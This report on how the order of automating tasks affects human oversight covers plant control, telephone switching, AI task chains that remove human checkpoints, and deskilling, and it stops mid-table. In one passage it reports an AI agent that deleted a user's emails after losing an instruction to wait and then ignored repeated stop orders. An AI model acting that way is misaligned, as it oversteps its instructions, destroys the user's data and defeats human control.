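# The order in which organizations hand tasks to AI, and what it does to safety

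## What does the order of automation mean, and what could it change?

The order of automation is the sequence in which the tasks of a job or process pass from people to machines. Organizations usually automate in stages, with people and machines sharing the job in between. Engineers have chosen such sequences for many decades in aviation, power stations and chemical plants. Organizations that adopt artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same choice over a much wider range of work.

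Half-automated plants show why the order of automation matters. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) gave the example of a plant where machines handle normal running and shutdown, while people handle start-up and anything abnormal. *Situations Saved by the Human Operator when Automation Failed* (Lackman and Söderlund, 2013), a study of a Swedish nuclear plant for the country's radiation safety authority, found a different split. Machines carried out nearly all the safety functions, mostly with no way for an operator to intervene, but managers had avoided automating everyday running more than necessary.

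The two plants could be equally automated by number of tasks, but their operators would still have very different jobs. In Bainbridge's plant, they mostly watch, and they operate the controls when the process is starting up or going wrong, which is when it is hardest to run. In the Swedish plant, they work with the process every day and so know how it behaves, but in an emergency the machinery acts first and they have few ways to stop it.

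### How process control works

Much of the evidence about the order of automation comes from plants like these, which use process control to keep temperatures, levels, pressures and flows where they should be. The basic unit of process control is the feedback loop. Suppose a tank should stay half full. A sensor measures the level, and a controller compares the reading with the target, or set point. If the level is too high, the controller opens the outlet valve a little, and the cycle repeats. The standard controller, called a PID controller, bases the size of each correction on the current error, the error built up over time and how fast the error is changing.

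Loops disturb one another, as when adding steam to correct a temperature upsets a pressure elsewhere. Advanced process control is software that sits above the loops and uses a model of how the variables interact to adjust several of them together. Companies usually add it after building the plant, where they expect it to be profitable. The control-room operator sits above both layers, watches the screens, changes set points and can switch a loop to manual and move the valve directly.

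Guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) distinguishes alarms, trips and interlocks, which all help protect against accidents. An alarm sounds or flashes when a reading leaves its normal range, and the operator then has to work out what is wrong and act. A trip brings the equipment to a safe state when a reading passes a safe limit, without the operator having to act. An interlock, in HSE's strict sense, blocks an action that could start an accident, whether the command comes from a person or the control system. Many engineers use "interlock" more loosely, for any automatic device that stops or blocks a process when a reading passes a set limit.

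According to HSE, safety calculations for a well-designed system typically assume that the operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the assumed rate may fall to one in a hundred. These figures are planning assumptions, not counts of real failures. Under them, a designer cannot rely on a person alone for a safety function that has to work more often than 99 times in 100.

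### Three orders, usually mixed

Danger-first automation can mean first handing over the tasks that can hurt the worker, such as cleaning the inside of a tank that may hold toxic fumes, or the tasks that can cause disaster if done badly, such as closing the valves that isolate a nuclear reactor. Automating the tank cleaning spares a worker a grave personal risk, and a botched job harms few other people. The reactor operator sits in a control room in no special danger, so automating the valves instead takes a person out of a decision where a mistake could harm a whole region.

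Cost-first automation starts with the tasks whose automation saves the most money, usually on labour. The automation researcher Toshiyuki Inagaki (2018) points out that when work is divided by cost alone, people keep even very monotonous tasks if machines for them would be too expensive. The tasks left to people may also be unrelated to one another, so a worker can easily assume the machine is handling something when it is not.

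Easiest-first automation starts with the tasks a machine can already do reliably. These tasks are often routine and may also take up many paid hours, so easiest-first and cost-first automation can start with the same tasks. They choose different tasks later, when the remaining savings are in work that machines do badly.

Real firms mix the orders. In 2022 the Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR announced that AI had run part of a chemical plant for 35 days. According to Yokogawa (2022), it handled operations that were beyond both PID and advanced process control and had required people to work the valves by hand. The plant has since passed to ENEOS Materials. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes why the team chose a purification tower where operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes. The team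 wanted a process that still needed frequent human action, posed a clear control problem, had useful data and mattered for stability, quality and energy use.

Those criteria combine ease with cost, and a good part of the saving came from using less steam rather than from paying less in wages. Before the AI took over, controlling the two valves was a leftover task, meaning work that people keep because nobody has yet automated it. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* attributes this to changes in the weather, which kept disturbing the column and which the existing controls handled poorly.

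The Swedish nuclear plant also had mixed motives. Its managers were wary of automating routine operation, but they automated the start-up of a turbine because the number of steps and readings overloaded the operators. Lackman and Söderlund write that cost, quality and time drive the choice in most businesses, and that safety matters more in high-risk industries. But they also cite a warning from the International Atomic Energy Agency that tasks can be left to people for convenience or economy, because they are hard to specify or automate.

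The order of automation matters even if machines eventually do everything, because people and machines have already shared the work for a long time. Bainbridge was writing about partly automated plants in 1983, and almost four decades later operators were still turning valves by hand at the Japanese column. Suppliers now want to automate the control room too. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reports a product meant for the petrochemical company Borouge International, but this is a supplier's announcement and doesn't show that the product can run a control room for years. Meanwhile, people will spend whole careers in partly automated plants, and some accidents will happen there.

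### Oversight, awareness and takeover

The order of automation could change three things that affect safety. One is human oversight, in which a person checks automated work and can correct or stop it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that oversight reduces risk only when the person has the power to change what happens, knows enough about the situation, controls their own actions and attention, and intends to do the job properly. Someone who can only observe, or whose stop button is broken, does not meet all four conditions.

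These conditions come from arguments that draw on psychology, law and philosophy rather than from an experiment, but lawmakers have arrived at similar ones. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text, will require makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people in charge can understand their abilities and limits, interpret their output, override them and halt them safely. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links the conditions to what the job consists of, since people are more likely to care about oversight work they find motivating. What a firm automates first determines much of what the job consists of.

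Situation awareness is knowing what a system is doing, what that means and what it will do next. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* describes the usual model, by the researcher Mica Endsley, in which each of these three levels depends on the one before. For example, an operator sees a rising temperature (perception), connects it with a falling flow and suspects a blocked pipe (comprehension), then expects the unit to shut down automatically within minutes (projection).

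In a takeover, a person resumes work that a machine was doing, which is harder than stopping the machine. For example, someone has to fly the aircraft after the autopilot disconnects, and Bainbridge argued that automation erodes the skills and knowledge this requires.

A person can have one of the three without the others. Plants have long made operators log readings to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An operator who does this has the duty to check the plant and the authority to stop it, but little awareness of its state.

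Summer Yue had the opposite trouble in February 2026, when Yue knew what an AI agent was doing but for some minutes could not stop it. Yue had told the agent, OpenClaw, to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until told (Willison, 2026). The inbox was so large that the agent condensed its record of the conversation and lost the instruction. Yue watched the deletions on a phone, repeatedly ordered the agent to stop, with no effect, and then ran to the computer on which it was operating.

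On 25 July 2006, operators at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden had to act without full information about the reactor. A short circuit outside the plant had damaged its power supplies. The reactor began to shut down automatically, but two of the four emergency diesel generators failed to start by themselves, and the control room lost the readings that showed the position of the control rods, which slow the nuclear reaction. After 22 minutes the staff connected the two generators by hand, recovered the readings and confirmed that the rods were in place. The case shows that people can still have the means to act after they lose awareness of a system's state. It cannot show how often such rescues succeed, because Lackman and Söderlund chose it as a case where human action made the difference.

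A single decision about what to automate may improve one of the three and damage another. Under the Swedish plant's policy, for example, everyday work keeps operators aware of the process, but the automatic safety functions leave them little power to intervene.

### Two older rules for dividing the work

Long before modern AI, engineers had rules for deciding who does what. The best known is the Fitts list, from a 1951 report on air traffic control that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited. de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint its 11 statements, which amount to this:

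| People did better in 1951 | Machines did better in 1951 |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and working flexibly | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
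| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgment | |

Read literally, the list assigns each task to whoever does it better. It contains no timetable, but tasks move from the human column to the machine column as machines improve, so applying the rule year after year automates tasks in roughly easiest-first order. The 1951 group admitted that they could not foresee what machines would be able to do. By 2011, de Winter and Dodou could already point to machine learning as a form of inductive reasoning and to computers that beat people at some face recognition, and the human column has shrunk further since.

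The main criticism of the list is that it assumes a machine can replace a person without changing the rest of the work. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"), Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that automation transforms people's work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so comparing strengths beforehand misses the real effects. Fitts also came to doubt the exercise, calling it "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962.

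De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a simple and largely accurate description of what designers automate. They point out that theories about partnership between people and machines give no explicit answer on whether to automate a given task. They also say critics have overlooked the rest of the 1951 report, which urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when they broke down. The two camps are partly answering different questions, because the list can predict fairly well which tasks will go to machines and still be a poor guide to the work left for people.

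Under the cruder leftover rule, designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. Allspaw (2013), in *A Mature Role for Automation*, quotes a cost-first version in which designers automate every subsystem that brings an economic benefit. Others automate whatever is easy to automate. In both versions, nobody plans the human job. Bainbridge complained that the operator can be left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support in doing them.

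Thomas Limoncelli, a system administrator, adds in *Automation Should Be Like Iron Man, Not Ultron* (Communications of the ACM) that the leftover work becomes both harder and rarer, so people get less practice at it. Yet his own team, which automated the repair of machines in a large computing cloud, sometimes found the reverse. Calls to the engineer on duty fell from one or two a day to less than one a week. With fewer tasks to think about, the team looked again at the most difficult one, a recovery procedure that risked losing customers' data, and replaced it with a procedure they had already automated. They had built the system to use the same methods and tools as the staff, to let them take over on request, and to alert them when it got stuck. This is one engineer's recollection of one team, but it suggests that the harm from the leftover rule depends partly on whether people can still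 follow what the machine does.

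## How do firms decide which tasks go first?

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, took most of a century to automate one task, connecting calls. Operators did this by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889. AT&T's regional companies installed their first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919 and replaced their last local operators on Santa Catalina Island, California, in 1978.

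*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) uses company records, newspaper reports and census data to explain AT&T's delay in replacing telephone operators with automatic switches. The delay was partly technical. In AT&T's trials in the early 1900s, the switches produced no real savings and no better service than operators did, and they needed about another decade to match operators on speed and errors.

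The larger obstacle was how much other work depended on the operators. The operator who answered a call also timed it, wrote the billing ticket and helped callers who did not know how to reach someone. AT&T had designed its telephones, directories, numbering and prices around operators. To replace them, it had to rewire exchanges, issue new handsets and directories, teach the public to dial and persuade regulators to accept new prices. In large cities, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits. They could not enter a name on a dial that had only numbers, so AT&T added letters beside the numbers to let them dial the start of the exchange's name.

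Feigenbaum and Gross explain the difficulty with a simple model. Automating a task saves money, but a firm also benefits when tasks that interact use the same technology. If that benefit exceeds the saving on each task, automating the central task alone loses money, however cheap the machine is. The firm then waits until the technology is good enough to justify changing the whole system.

### Why the big cities came first

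Once AT&T had a workable automatic system, it began with large cities, because the cost of manual switching grew faster than the network. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so one with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion. Operators in a large city had to reach more switchboard positions, learn more exchange names and pass more calls to one another. In 1917 AT&T advised its regional companies to automate local service in large cities with several exchanges.

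The census and newspaper data show the same order. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least partly automated their switching. The share was 79% for cities ranked 51 to 100, 31% for those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% for the rest. Smaller places had to wait for the technology to improve or for their own networks to grow, including Santa Catalina, which had about 2,000 residents when its switching was automated.

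Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that AT&T automated slowly because it was a regulated monopoly with little reason to hurry, partly because regulation let the company justify higher prices by investing in equipment. Britain and Australia, where state postal services ran the telephones, also took more than 60 years to get from their first automatic exchange to their last manual one. The data do not show that cities with tighter labour markets for young women automated sooner, although AT&T had complained of a shortage of operators.

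Some small independent companies adopted Strowger's switch early, especially in rural exchanges, where it was hard to staff a switchboard day and night. They started with small towns because they wanted to offer service at all hours, whereas companies that wanted to contain costs installed the switch in big cities first.

In cities where AT&T automated, operators still handled long-distance calls, information and emergencies. The average age of the remaining operators rose, which Feigenbaum and Gross read as a sign that the work left to them needed more experience.

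### How a chain of AI steps removes checkpoints

The links between tasks held automation back at AT&T, but with AI they can also speed it up, because one system can often do several neighbouring steps. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a firm that divides a sequence of steps between people and AI to use as little of its workers' time as possible.

Each step can be manual, augmented or automated. A person does a manual step without AI. In an augmented step, AI does the work and a person checks the result. In an automated step, AI does the work and passes the result to another AI step without a check. An AI chain is a run of automated steps that ends in an augmented one. For example, when a data scientist asks for a report, AI might fetch the data, run the analysis and write the report, and the data scientist then checks only the report.

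Suppose that it takes a worker time t to prompt AI and check one attempt, and that each attempt succeeds with probability q. The worker repeats this until an attempt succeeds, which takes 1/q attempts on average, so the expected cost is t/q. In a chain, every step has to succeed in the same attempt, and the expected cost becomes

t / (q1 × q2 × ... × qn)

where t is the time of one check on the last output and each q is the success rate of one step. A longer chain is more likely to fail, but it needs no extra kind of check.

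Demirer and colleagues give a three-step example with abstract steps. To picture it, imagine a worker who collects records, selects the relevant ones and drafts a summary. The labels are only an illustration, but the times and success rates in this table are theirs:

| Step | Time to do it by hand | Time to prompt AI and check once | AI's success rate | Expected cost if AI does this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
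| Collecting | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| Selecting | 6 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 11.7 |
| Drafting | 8 | 4 | 0.90 | 4.4 |

If the firm considers each step separately, a person should collect and select and AI should draft, for a total cost of 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4. If AI does all three steps in one chain, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.2565, and the expected cost is 4/0.2565 = 15.6. On average, the worker looks at about four summaries and rejects about three.

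Most of the saving from handing AI the whole chain comes from no longer checking what it collects. AI collects very reliably, but checking its collection takes as long as collecting by hand, so handing over that step alone isn't worthwhile. The chain also removes the check after selecting, and people no longer inspect the material in the course of working with it.

The firm also gives AI the selecting step, even though people do it better. By the formula, including that step adds about 10.4 units of time to the chain and saves the worker only 6. But selecting comes between collecting and drafting, so if a person does it, the chain breaks, and someone has to collect the records by hand or check AI's collection. Either takes 25 units, while including collecting in the chain adds only about 0.8. The firm accepts a small loss on selecting to get the large saving on collecting.

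A firm could compromise by keeping one checkpoint after selecting, the step where AI fails most often. The same formula gives a total time of 16.7 for that arrangement, about 7% more than the full chain. A firm that minimizes time would still drop the checkpoint, because the model includes only time and not the harm a bad summary could do. If the firm cared about that harm, it could keep the checkpoint for little extra time, at least with these numbers.

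The order of the steps matters too. In another of their examples, a workflow has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, the cheapest choice is to use no AI. If the two steps AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI does both and a person checks once. A person does the steps that AI does badly and sees the work that came before, so those steps act as checkpoints.

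These checkpoints can disappear suddenly. In an example from Demirer and colleagues, a firm starts without AI and, as AI improves, hands over drafting, the easier step. Past a certain threshold, it also hands over selecting and links the two steps in a chain, which removes the check between them. At that point AI still succeeds at selecting only about 42% of the time.

Over a longer period, the firm can also redesign jobs so that it pays only for the skills each job needs. In the model, an automated step requires no human skill because nobody handles it. A firm that followed this logic could end up employing someone who can judge a finished summary and reject it, but who might not be able to take over the work because they never learned to collect or select records.

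### What if the last check misses failures?

Demirer and colleagues assume that the final check catches every failed attempt, but real checks miss some. The figures in the next table are this report's own calculations using the numbers from the example, not results from their paper.

Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and m the share of failed attempts that the check misses. Suppose the worker never rejects good work. The worker then accepts an attempt with probability p + m(1 − p). The faulty share of accepted work is m(1 − p) / (p + m(1 − p)), and the expected cost is t / (p + m(1 − p)).

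| Failed attempts that the check misses | Faulty share of accepted work, whole chain | Faulty share, drafting alone | Expected cost of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 15.6 |
| 1% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 15.2 |
| 10% | 22% | 1.1% | 12.1 |

If the worker misses the same share of failures in both cases, the chain lets through about 20 times as many faulty outputs as the drafting step alone. Most of the chain's attempts fail, so the worker has many more failures to catch. To match drafting alone, where 1.1% of outputs are faulty, the worker could miss only about 0.4% of the chain's failed attempts.

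The 10% figure is an assumption about how well people check AI's work, not a measurement. It matches the failure rate that HSE's guidance typically assumes for operators who respond to alarms, but reading a summary is a different task. The calculation also treats attempts as independent, as Demirer and colleagues do. If AI tends to repeat the same mistake, a worker may need more than four attempts, or may get tired of rejecting them.

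The last column implies that a worse check makes the chain seem faster, because the worker accepts faulty work sooner and stops. A firm that measures time per summary and does not trace later errors would record careless checking as a gain in productivity.

People make mistakes in their own steps too, so comparing the chain's 22% with a human error rate of zero would be wrong. Suppose a person collects and selects, AI drafts, and nobody catches the person's errors. This arrangement would produce as many faulty summaries as the chain if the person got each of those two steps wrong about 11% of the time. That error rate is plausible for some work, and the chain would then be no worse, but it would be much worse for work that people do carefully and well.

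### Do real workflows look like this?

Demirer and colleagues tested their model on two collections of workflows. The first draws on roughly 18,000 tasks in O\*NET, the US database of occupations. They combined these with human ratings of which tasks AI could speed up and with Anthropic's records of which tasks people bring to its AI, Claude. The second consists of 525 business processes, such as procurement and order management, from an industry association whose members write down the steps in the order they perform them.

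The steps that AI does sit next to each other, as chains would require, more often than they do in 1,000 random rearrangements of the same data. But the runs are short, averaging 1.45 steps in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes, and most AI steps in these data still stand alone.

When similar tasks in different occupations were compared, a task was more likely to go to AI if a neighbouring task did. The likelihood was about 11 percentage points higher for each such neighbour in the simplest comparison, and 4 to 6 points higher after adjustment for the type of occupation or task. After those adjustments, tasks two places away made no clear difference.

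The last test was whether firms use less AI when the steps suited to it are scattered through a workflow. They did in the business processes. In the occupations, the estimates pointed the same way but were too small and imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The weakest part of the data is the order of the steps. O\*NET does not record any order, so Demirer and colleagues asked a language model to put each occupation's tasks in a sensible order. They varied the instructions and checked the method against workflows with a known order, and the results held up. The business processes have a real order, but they had to infer AI use by matching each step to the most similar O\*NET task, and only 4% of the steps had a record of AI use after matching.

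A more serious gap for human oversight is that the data cannot reliably separate steps that somebody checked from steps that nobody did, so Demirer and colleagues count both as done by AI. They have evidence that AI steps cluster, which fits the idea that firms are removing checkpoints, but they did not observe a missing checkpoint. Their results are also associations, and AI steps could cluster because neighbouring tasks resemble each other in ways that the adjustments do not capture.

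### Why firms may not go one task at a time

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, reach a similar conclusion about sudden changes from a different starting point. In their model, the qualities of all the tasks multiply together, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines do not do. If five tasks share ten hours, each gets two. After a machine takes over one task, the other four can get two and a half hours each, and the worker does them better.

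Automating one task therefore changes what the firm would gain from automating the next, so it may be best to automate several at once, even if machines improve gradually. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay on the same work, Gans concludes that firms may adopt tools as a package rather than in sequence.

The two models lead to different expectations about the work that people keep. In Gans's example, a radiologist who no longer does routine triage can spend longer on difficult diagnoses. In Demirer and colleagues' model, the firm treats the freed time as a saving. The outcome depends largely on whether the firm lets people keep the freed hours. Neither model covers whether the remaining work lets people see what the machine is doing.

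Other tasks may come first because they have few links to the rest of the organization. In *AI Adoption and Systemwide Change*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue that relying on AI makes decisions vary more, which causes trouble if other decisions depend on them. For instance, a shop that lets AI change its orders every day needs suppliers and storage that can handle the changes. AT&T faced the same kind of obstacle with its telephone numbers and billing.

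The availability of data can also set the order. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), Farboodi, Koh and Xia build a theoretical model in which doing a task produces data that help to automate it and sometimes similar tasks. In the model, automation begins where data are plentiful and can spread from there to related tasks, while tasks with few links to others are automated much later. The team at ENEOS Materials used similar reasoning when it looked for a process with useful data.

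Firms can also automate only part of a task. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, point out that good accuracy is often cheap while near-perfect accuracy can cost far more, so a firm may pay for an AI that handles most cases and keep people for the rest. They applied this reasoning to 420 visual tasks, such as inspecting images, and estimated that individual firms could profitably automate work worth about 11% of the pay for those tasks. Most of the estimated saving came from partial automation.

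That share rises sharply if many firms can use the same AI service and split the cost of developing it. Li and colleagues use this to explain why early adoption is concentrated in large firms and standardized tasks. A large user can spread a fixed cost over more work, as AT&T could in big cities. But the estimates cover only computer vision and depend on the prices of the systems studied, so the boundary will move as AI gets cheaper.

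### What people have handed to AI so far

Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude to do are among the more detailed evidence on which tasks people have given to AI. They cover only Anthropic's customers, and they don't show which tasks firms have decided to automate, because an employee may use Claude without any decision by the employer.

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Economic Index* described a familiar pattern in which firms adopt a new technology for a narrow set of tasks before using it more generally. Its later data only partly fit this pattern. On Claude.ai, the company's chat service, the ten most common tasks made up 24% of use in November 2025 and 19% in February 2026, as The Decoder reported, so use was spreading to other tasks. Coding was still the largest use, at 35%. But among businesses that build Claude into their own software, Anthropic found that use became more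 concentrated between August and November 2025.

Software is a good candidate for several of the reasons above. Data is plentiful, and a programmer can often test the result. Writing code also involves many consecutive steps that AI can do, so it suits long chains. We can't tell from the usage figures which of these reasons mattered most.

In its June report, Anthropic (2026) examined what people got from their conversations. In work conversations in its chat product and in Cowork, which handles longer tasks, people most often asked for documents and reports (20%), followed by explanations (9%), email drafts (7%) and analyses or summaries (6%). A person can read most of these before using them, which leaves an obvious place for a checkpoint, though people may not use it.

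Anthropic also rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude decided little when doing calculations and translations and a lot when making apps, websites and presentations. People gave it more freedom in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where ratings averaged 0.37 points higher than in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of that difference came from people leaving more decisions to Claude on the same kind of task, and a gap remained when Anthropic compared conversations that used the same model.

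In chat and Cowork, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of exchange between the person and Claude. In Claude Code, the median session that produced one had a single human prompt. Each round is a chance to notice a mistake or change direction, so Claude Code users had far fewer possible checkpoints, typically just one at the end. The people who choose Claude Code may well differ from those who use chat, and a single prompt does not prove that nobody read the article carefully afterwards. Still, a single-prompt session is close to what an AI chain would look like from outside.

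Use has not moved steadily in that direction. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that the share of collaborative use had risen slightly, both on Claude.ai and among customers who reach Claude through their own software. In the June data, conversations about work from better-paid occupations had about one and a half times as many user turns as conversations about lower-paid work. People seem to have stayed more involved in better-paid work, although pay is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake would do.

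Workers' preferences also influence which tasks go first. Anthropic surveyed its users from April 2026 and linked about 9,700 responses to usage records. Just over half hoped that in ten years AI would automate the tedious parts of their jobs, and over half hoped to be working with AI on things that felt meaningful. Respondents most often said that AI would never be able to do tasks that need judgment and knowledge of the situation. Experienced workers were especially likely to add building trust and managing people.

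If these users set the order, the boring tasks would go first. That order would often resemble easiest-first, since many boring tasks are routine. But Bainbridge's operators also found monitoring dull, and a person who hands over monitoring gives up a view of the process. The respondents were also far from typical workers. About 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% were women. They were describing hopes for the whole economy, and their employers may have other priorities.

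A brief search, mainly of papers since June 2025, found no study that directly compares different orders of automation. Demirer and colleagues compare ways of dividing the work at a single moment. Feigenbaum and Gross could compare cities in the Bell System before and after automation because the cities automated at different times. That is closer to a natural experiment, but every city handed over the same task. A direct comparison would need to follow similar workplaces that handed over different tasks first, for long enough to see how well people could still check the work and take it back.

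## What does a person need in order to take over from a machine?

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge argued that a person who takes over a plant from its automatic controls needs manual skill, an understanding of how the process behaves and knowledge of its current state. People who run a plant by hand get all three from the work, but people who supervise a machine have to get them some other way, and they usually need them when something has already gone wrong.

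Bainbridge's paper appeared four years after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) recounts that investigators found operator errors had contributed to the accident, and that managers, designers and regulators called for removing operators from such systems. Bainbridge replied that removing people from the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder for them.

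### Skill, knowledge and a current picture

An experienced operator can bring a temperature to a new level quickly and smoothly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again. Bainbridge drew this contrast from studies of process operators and added that the finer parts of the skill, such as how far to move a control and when, fade without use. An expert may therefore handle the plant like a beginner after years of watching a machine run it.

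Loss of skill also makes faults harder to diagnose. If the temperature swings after a takeover, an operator who is out of practice can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was too large. The operator has to wait to see the effect of each action, and correcting mistakes adds to the workload. Yet the plant is probably already behaving abnormally, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

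An operator facing an unfamiliar fault also has to work out a new response, which takes knowledge of the process. According to Bainbridge, people build this knowledge by acting on the process and seeing what happens, and they recall it easily only if they use it often. Trainees who learn the theory in a classroom without practical exercises understand little of it and forget much of what they do understand. Written procedures can't cover every possible failure, so plants train operators to follow instructions but rely on them to think when no instruction applies.

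A person taking over needs a current picture of the process, which takes minutes rather than years to build. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They took in the readings, predicted what would happen and planned what to do. For example, an operator might work out that a tank would be nearly full in 20 minutes and decide which valve to open then. Someone who has only been supervising and must act at once has to do without this preparation. However, nobody has shown that a safe takeover needs 15 to 30 minutes of it.

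The three needs matter most when someone has to keep the process going while working out what is wrong, as in an aircraft in flight. They matter less when a failure develops within seconds, where Bainbridge thought that only an automatic response would be fast enough, or when shutting down is so simple and cheap that a machine can do it.

### Why watching does not keep a person ready

An operator cannot stay ready for long just by watching the machine closely. Bainbridge cited research on vigilance, going back to 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Nearly every look at such a display confirms that nothing has changed, and the watcher has no other task that requires looking. Telling operators to concentrate does not help, because they lose attention even when they are trying.

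Someone controlling the process by hand has to read the level to set the valve, and so notices when the level is abnormal. That person may still miss changes in readings that the task does not use. Strauch describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automatic one.

Designers use alarms to monitor equipment, but someone still has to notice when the alarms fail, and operators stop checking equipment that has worked well for a long time. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. If a pipe is slowly blocking, for instance, the controller keeps opening a valve further to hold the flow steady. The flow reading looks normal until the valve is fully open, and by then the operator has little time left to respond.

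Assigning the monitoring to someone with less training doesn't help either. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) restates Bainbridge's point that unskilled monitors would not understand what they were seeing or know what to look for, and would be useless if they had to take over.

Even a skilled and attentive monitor can be too slow to check a computer's decisions. If designers can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than a person, using more data and more exact criteria. The operator cannot repeat the calculation fast enough to check in real time whether the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the firm installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough for the task, that judgment is a poor test of the computer. Designers could make the computer work at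 a pace and by methods that people can follow, but this might make it less efficient.

The argument applies less to work that can wait. A person can spend an hour checking a report that AI wrote in a minute, if the employer allows the hour, and a programmer can test code without writing it again. The argument applies fully when each decision takes effect immediately, as in a chemical plant or when an AI agent is deleting someone's emails.

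### The first supervisors and their successors

The first people to supervise an automated plant have often run it by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems of the early 1980s relied on these supervisors' skills, which later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

This generation effect can make a new system look safer than it will be later. Operators lose track of the current state of the process as soon as they stop controlling it, but an experienced operator can catch up within the hour. Manual skill fades more slowly. Knowledge of the process may last for much of a career in people who once used it every day, but their successors never acquire it. A firm that tests its takeover arrangements in the first few years is mostly testing people who learned by running the process themselves. As they retire, the firm can lose the ability to take over, even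 if the machinery stays the same.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on operator training, because operators so rarely get to practise on them. Operators may feel this lack of practice themselves. At one automated plant that Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

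How many tasks an organization hands to AI matters less than whether people relied on the early ones to maintain their skill and knowledge. At the ENEOS Materials column, operators used to adjust the valves roughly 32 times in an eight-hour shift. Each adjustment exercised their skill, tested their understanding of the column and made them check its state. Giving that task to AI took away all this practice at once. Having a machine clean a tank would have taken away much less of the control room operators' practice, although a worker inside the tank might notice corrosion that nobody else sees.

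Automating the easiest tasks first risks leaving people unprepared to take over, because those routine tasks often give them the most practice. However, keeping a routine task does not guarantee that they will be ready. Small daily corrections teach an operator how the process normally behaves, but an emergency may require actions that nobody has practised.

Bainbridge drew on other people's research and did not measure operators before and after automation. Researchers have begun to measure people who work with AI this way.

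### Do doctors get worse at finding growths without AI?

The best-known measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer.

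Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. After that, the centres switched the AI on or off depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the centres had AI with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell 6 percentage points, from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points), and the drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

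This was an observational study of past records, and something other than AI could explain the result. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations nearly doubled, to 1,382 including those with AI, and the new patients may have differed in ways the records did not capture. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The two centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, which could be partly regression to the mean, where unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

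If AI did cause the drop, a change in attention or habit seems a more likely reason than fading skill over three months. The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience and still did 47% of their examinations without AI in the second period, so they had plenty of practice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when AI was on.

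A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the levels in the table are not directly comparable between countries.

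| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
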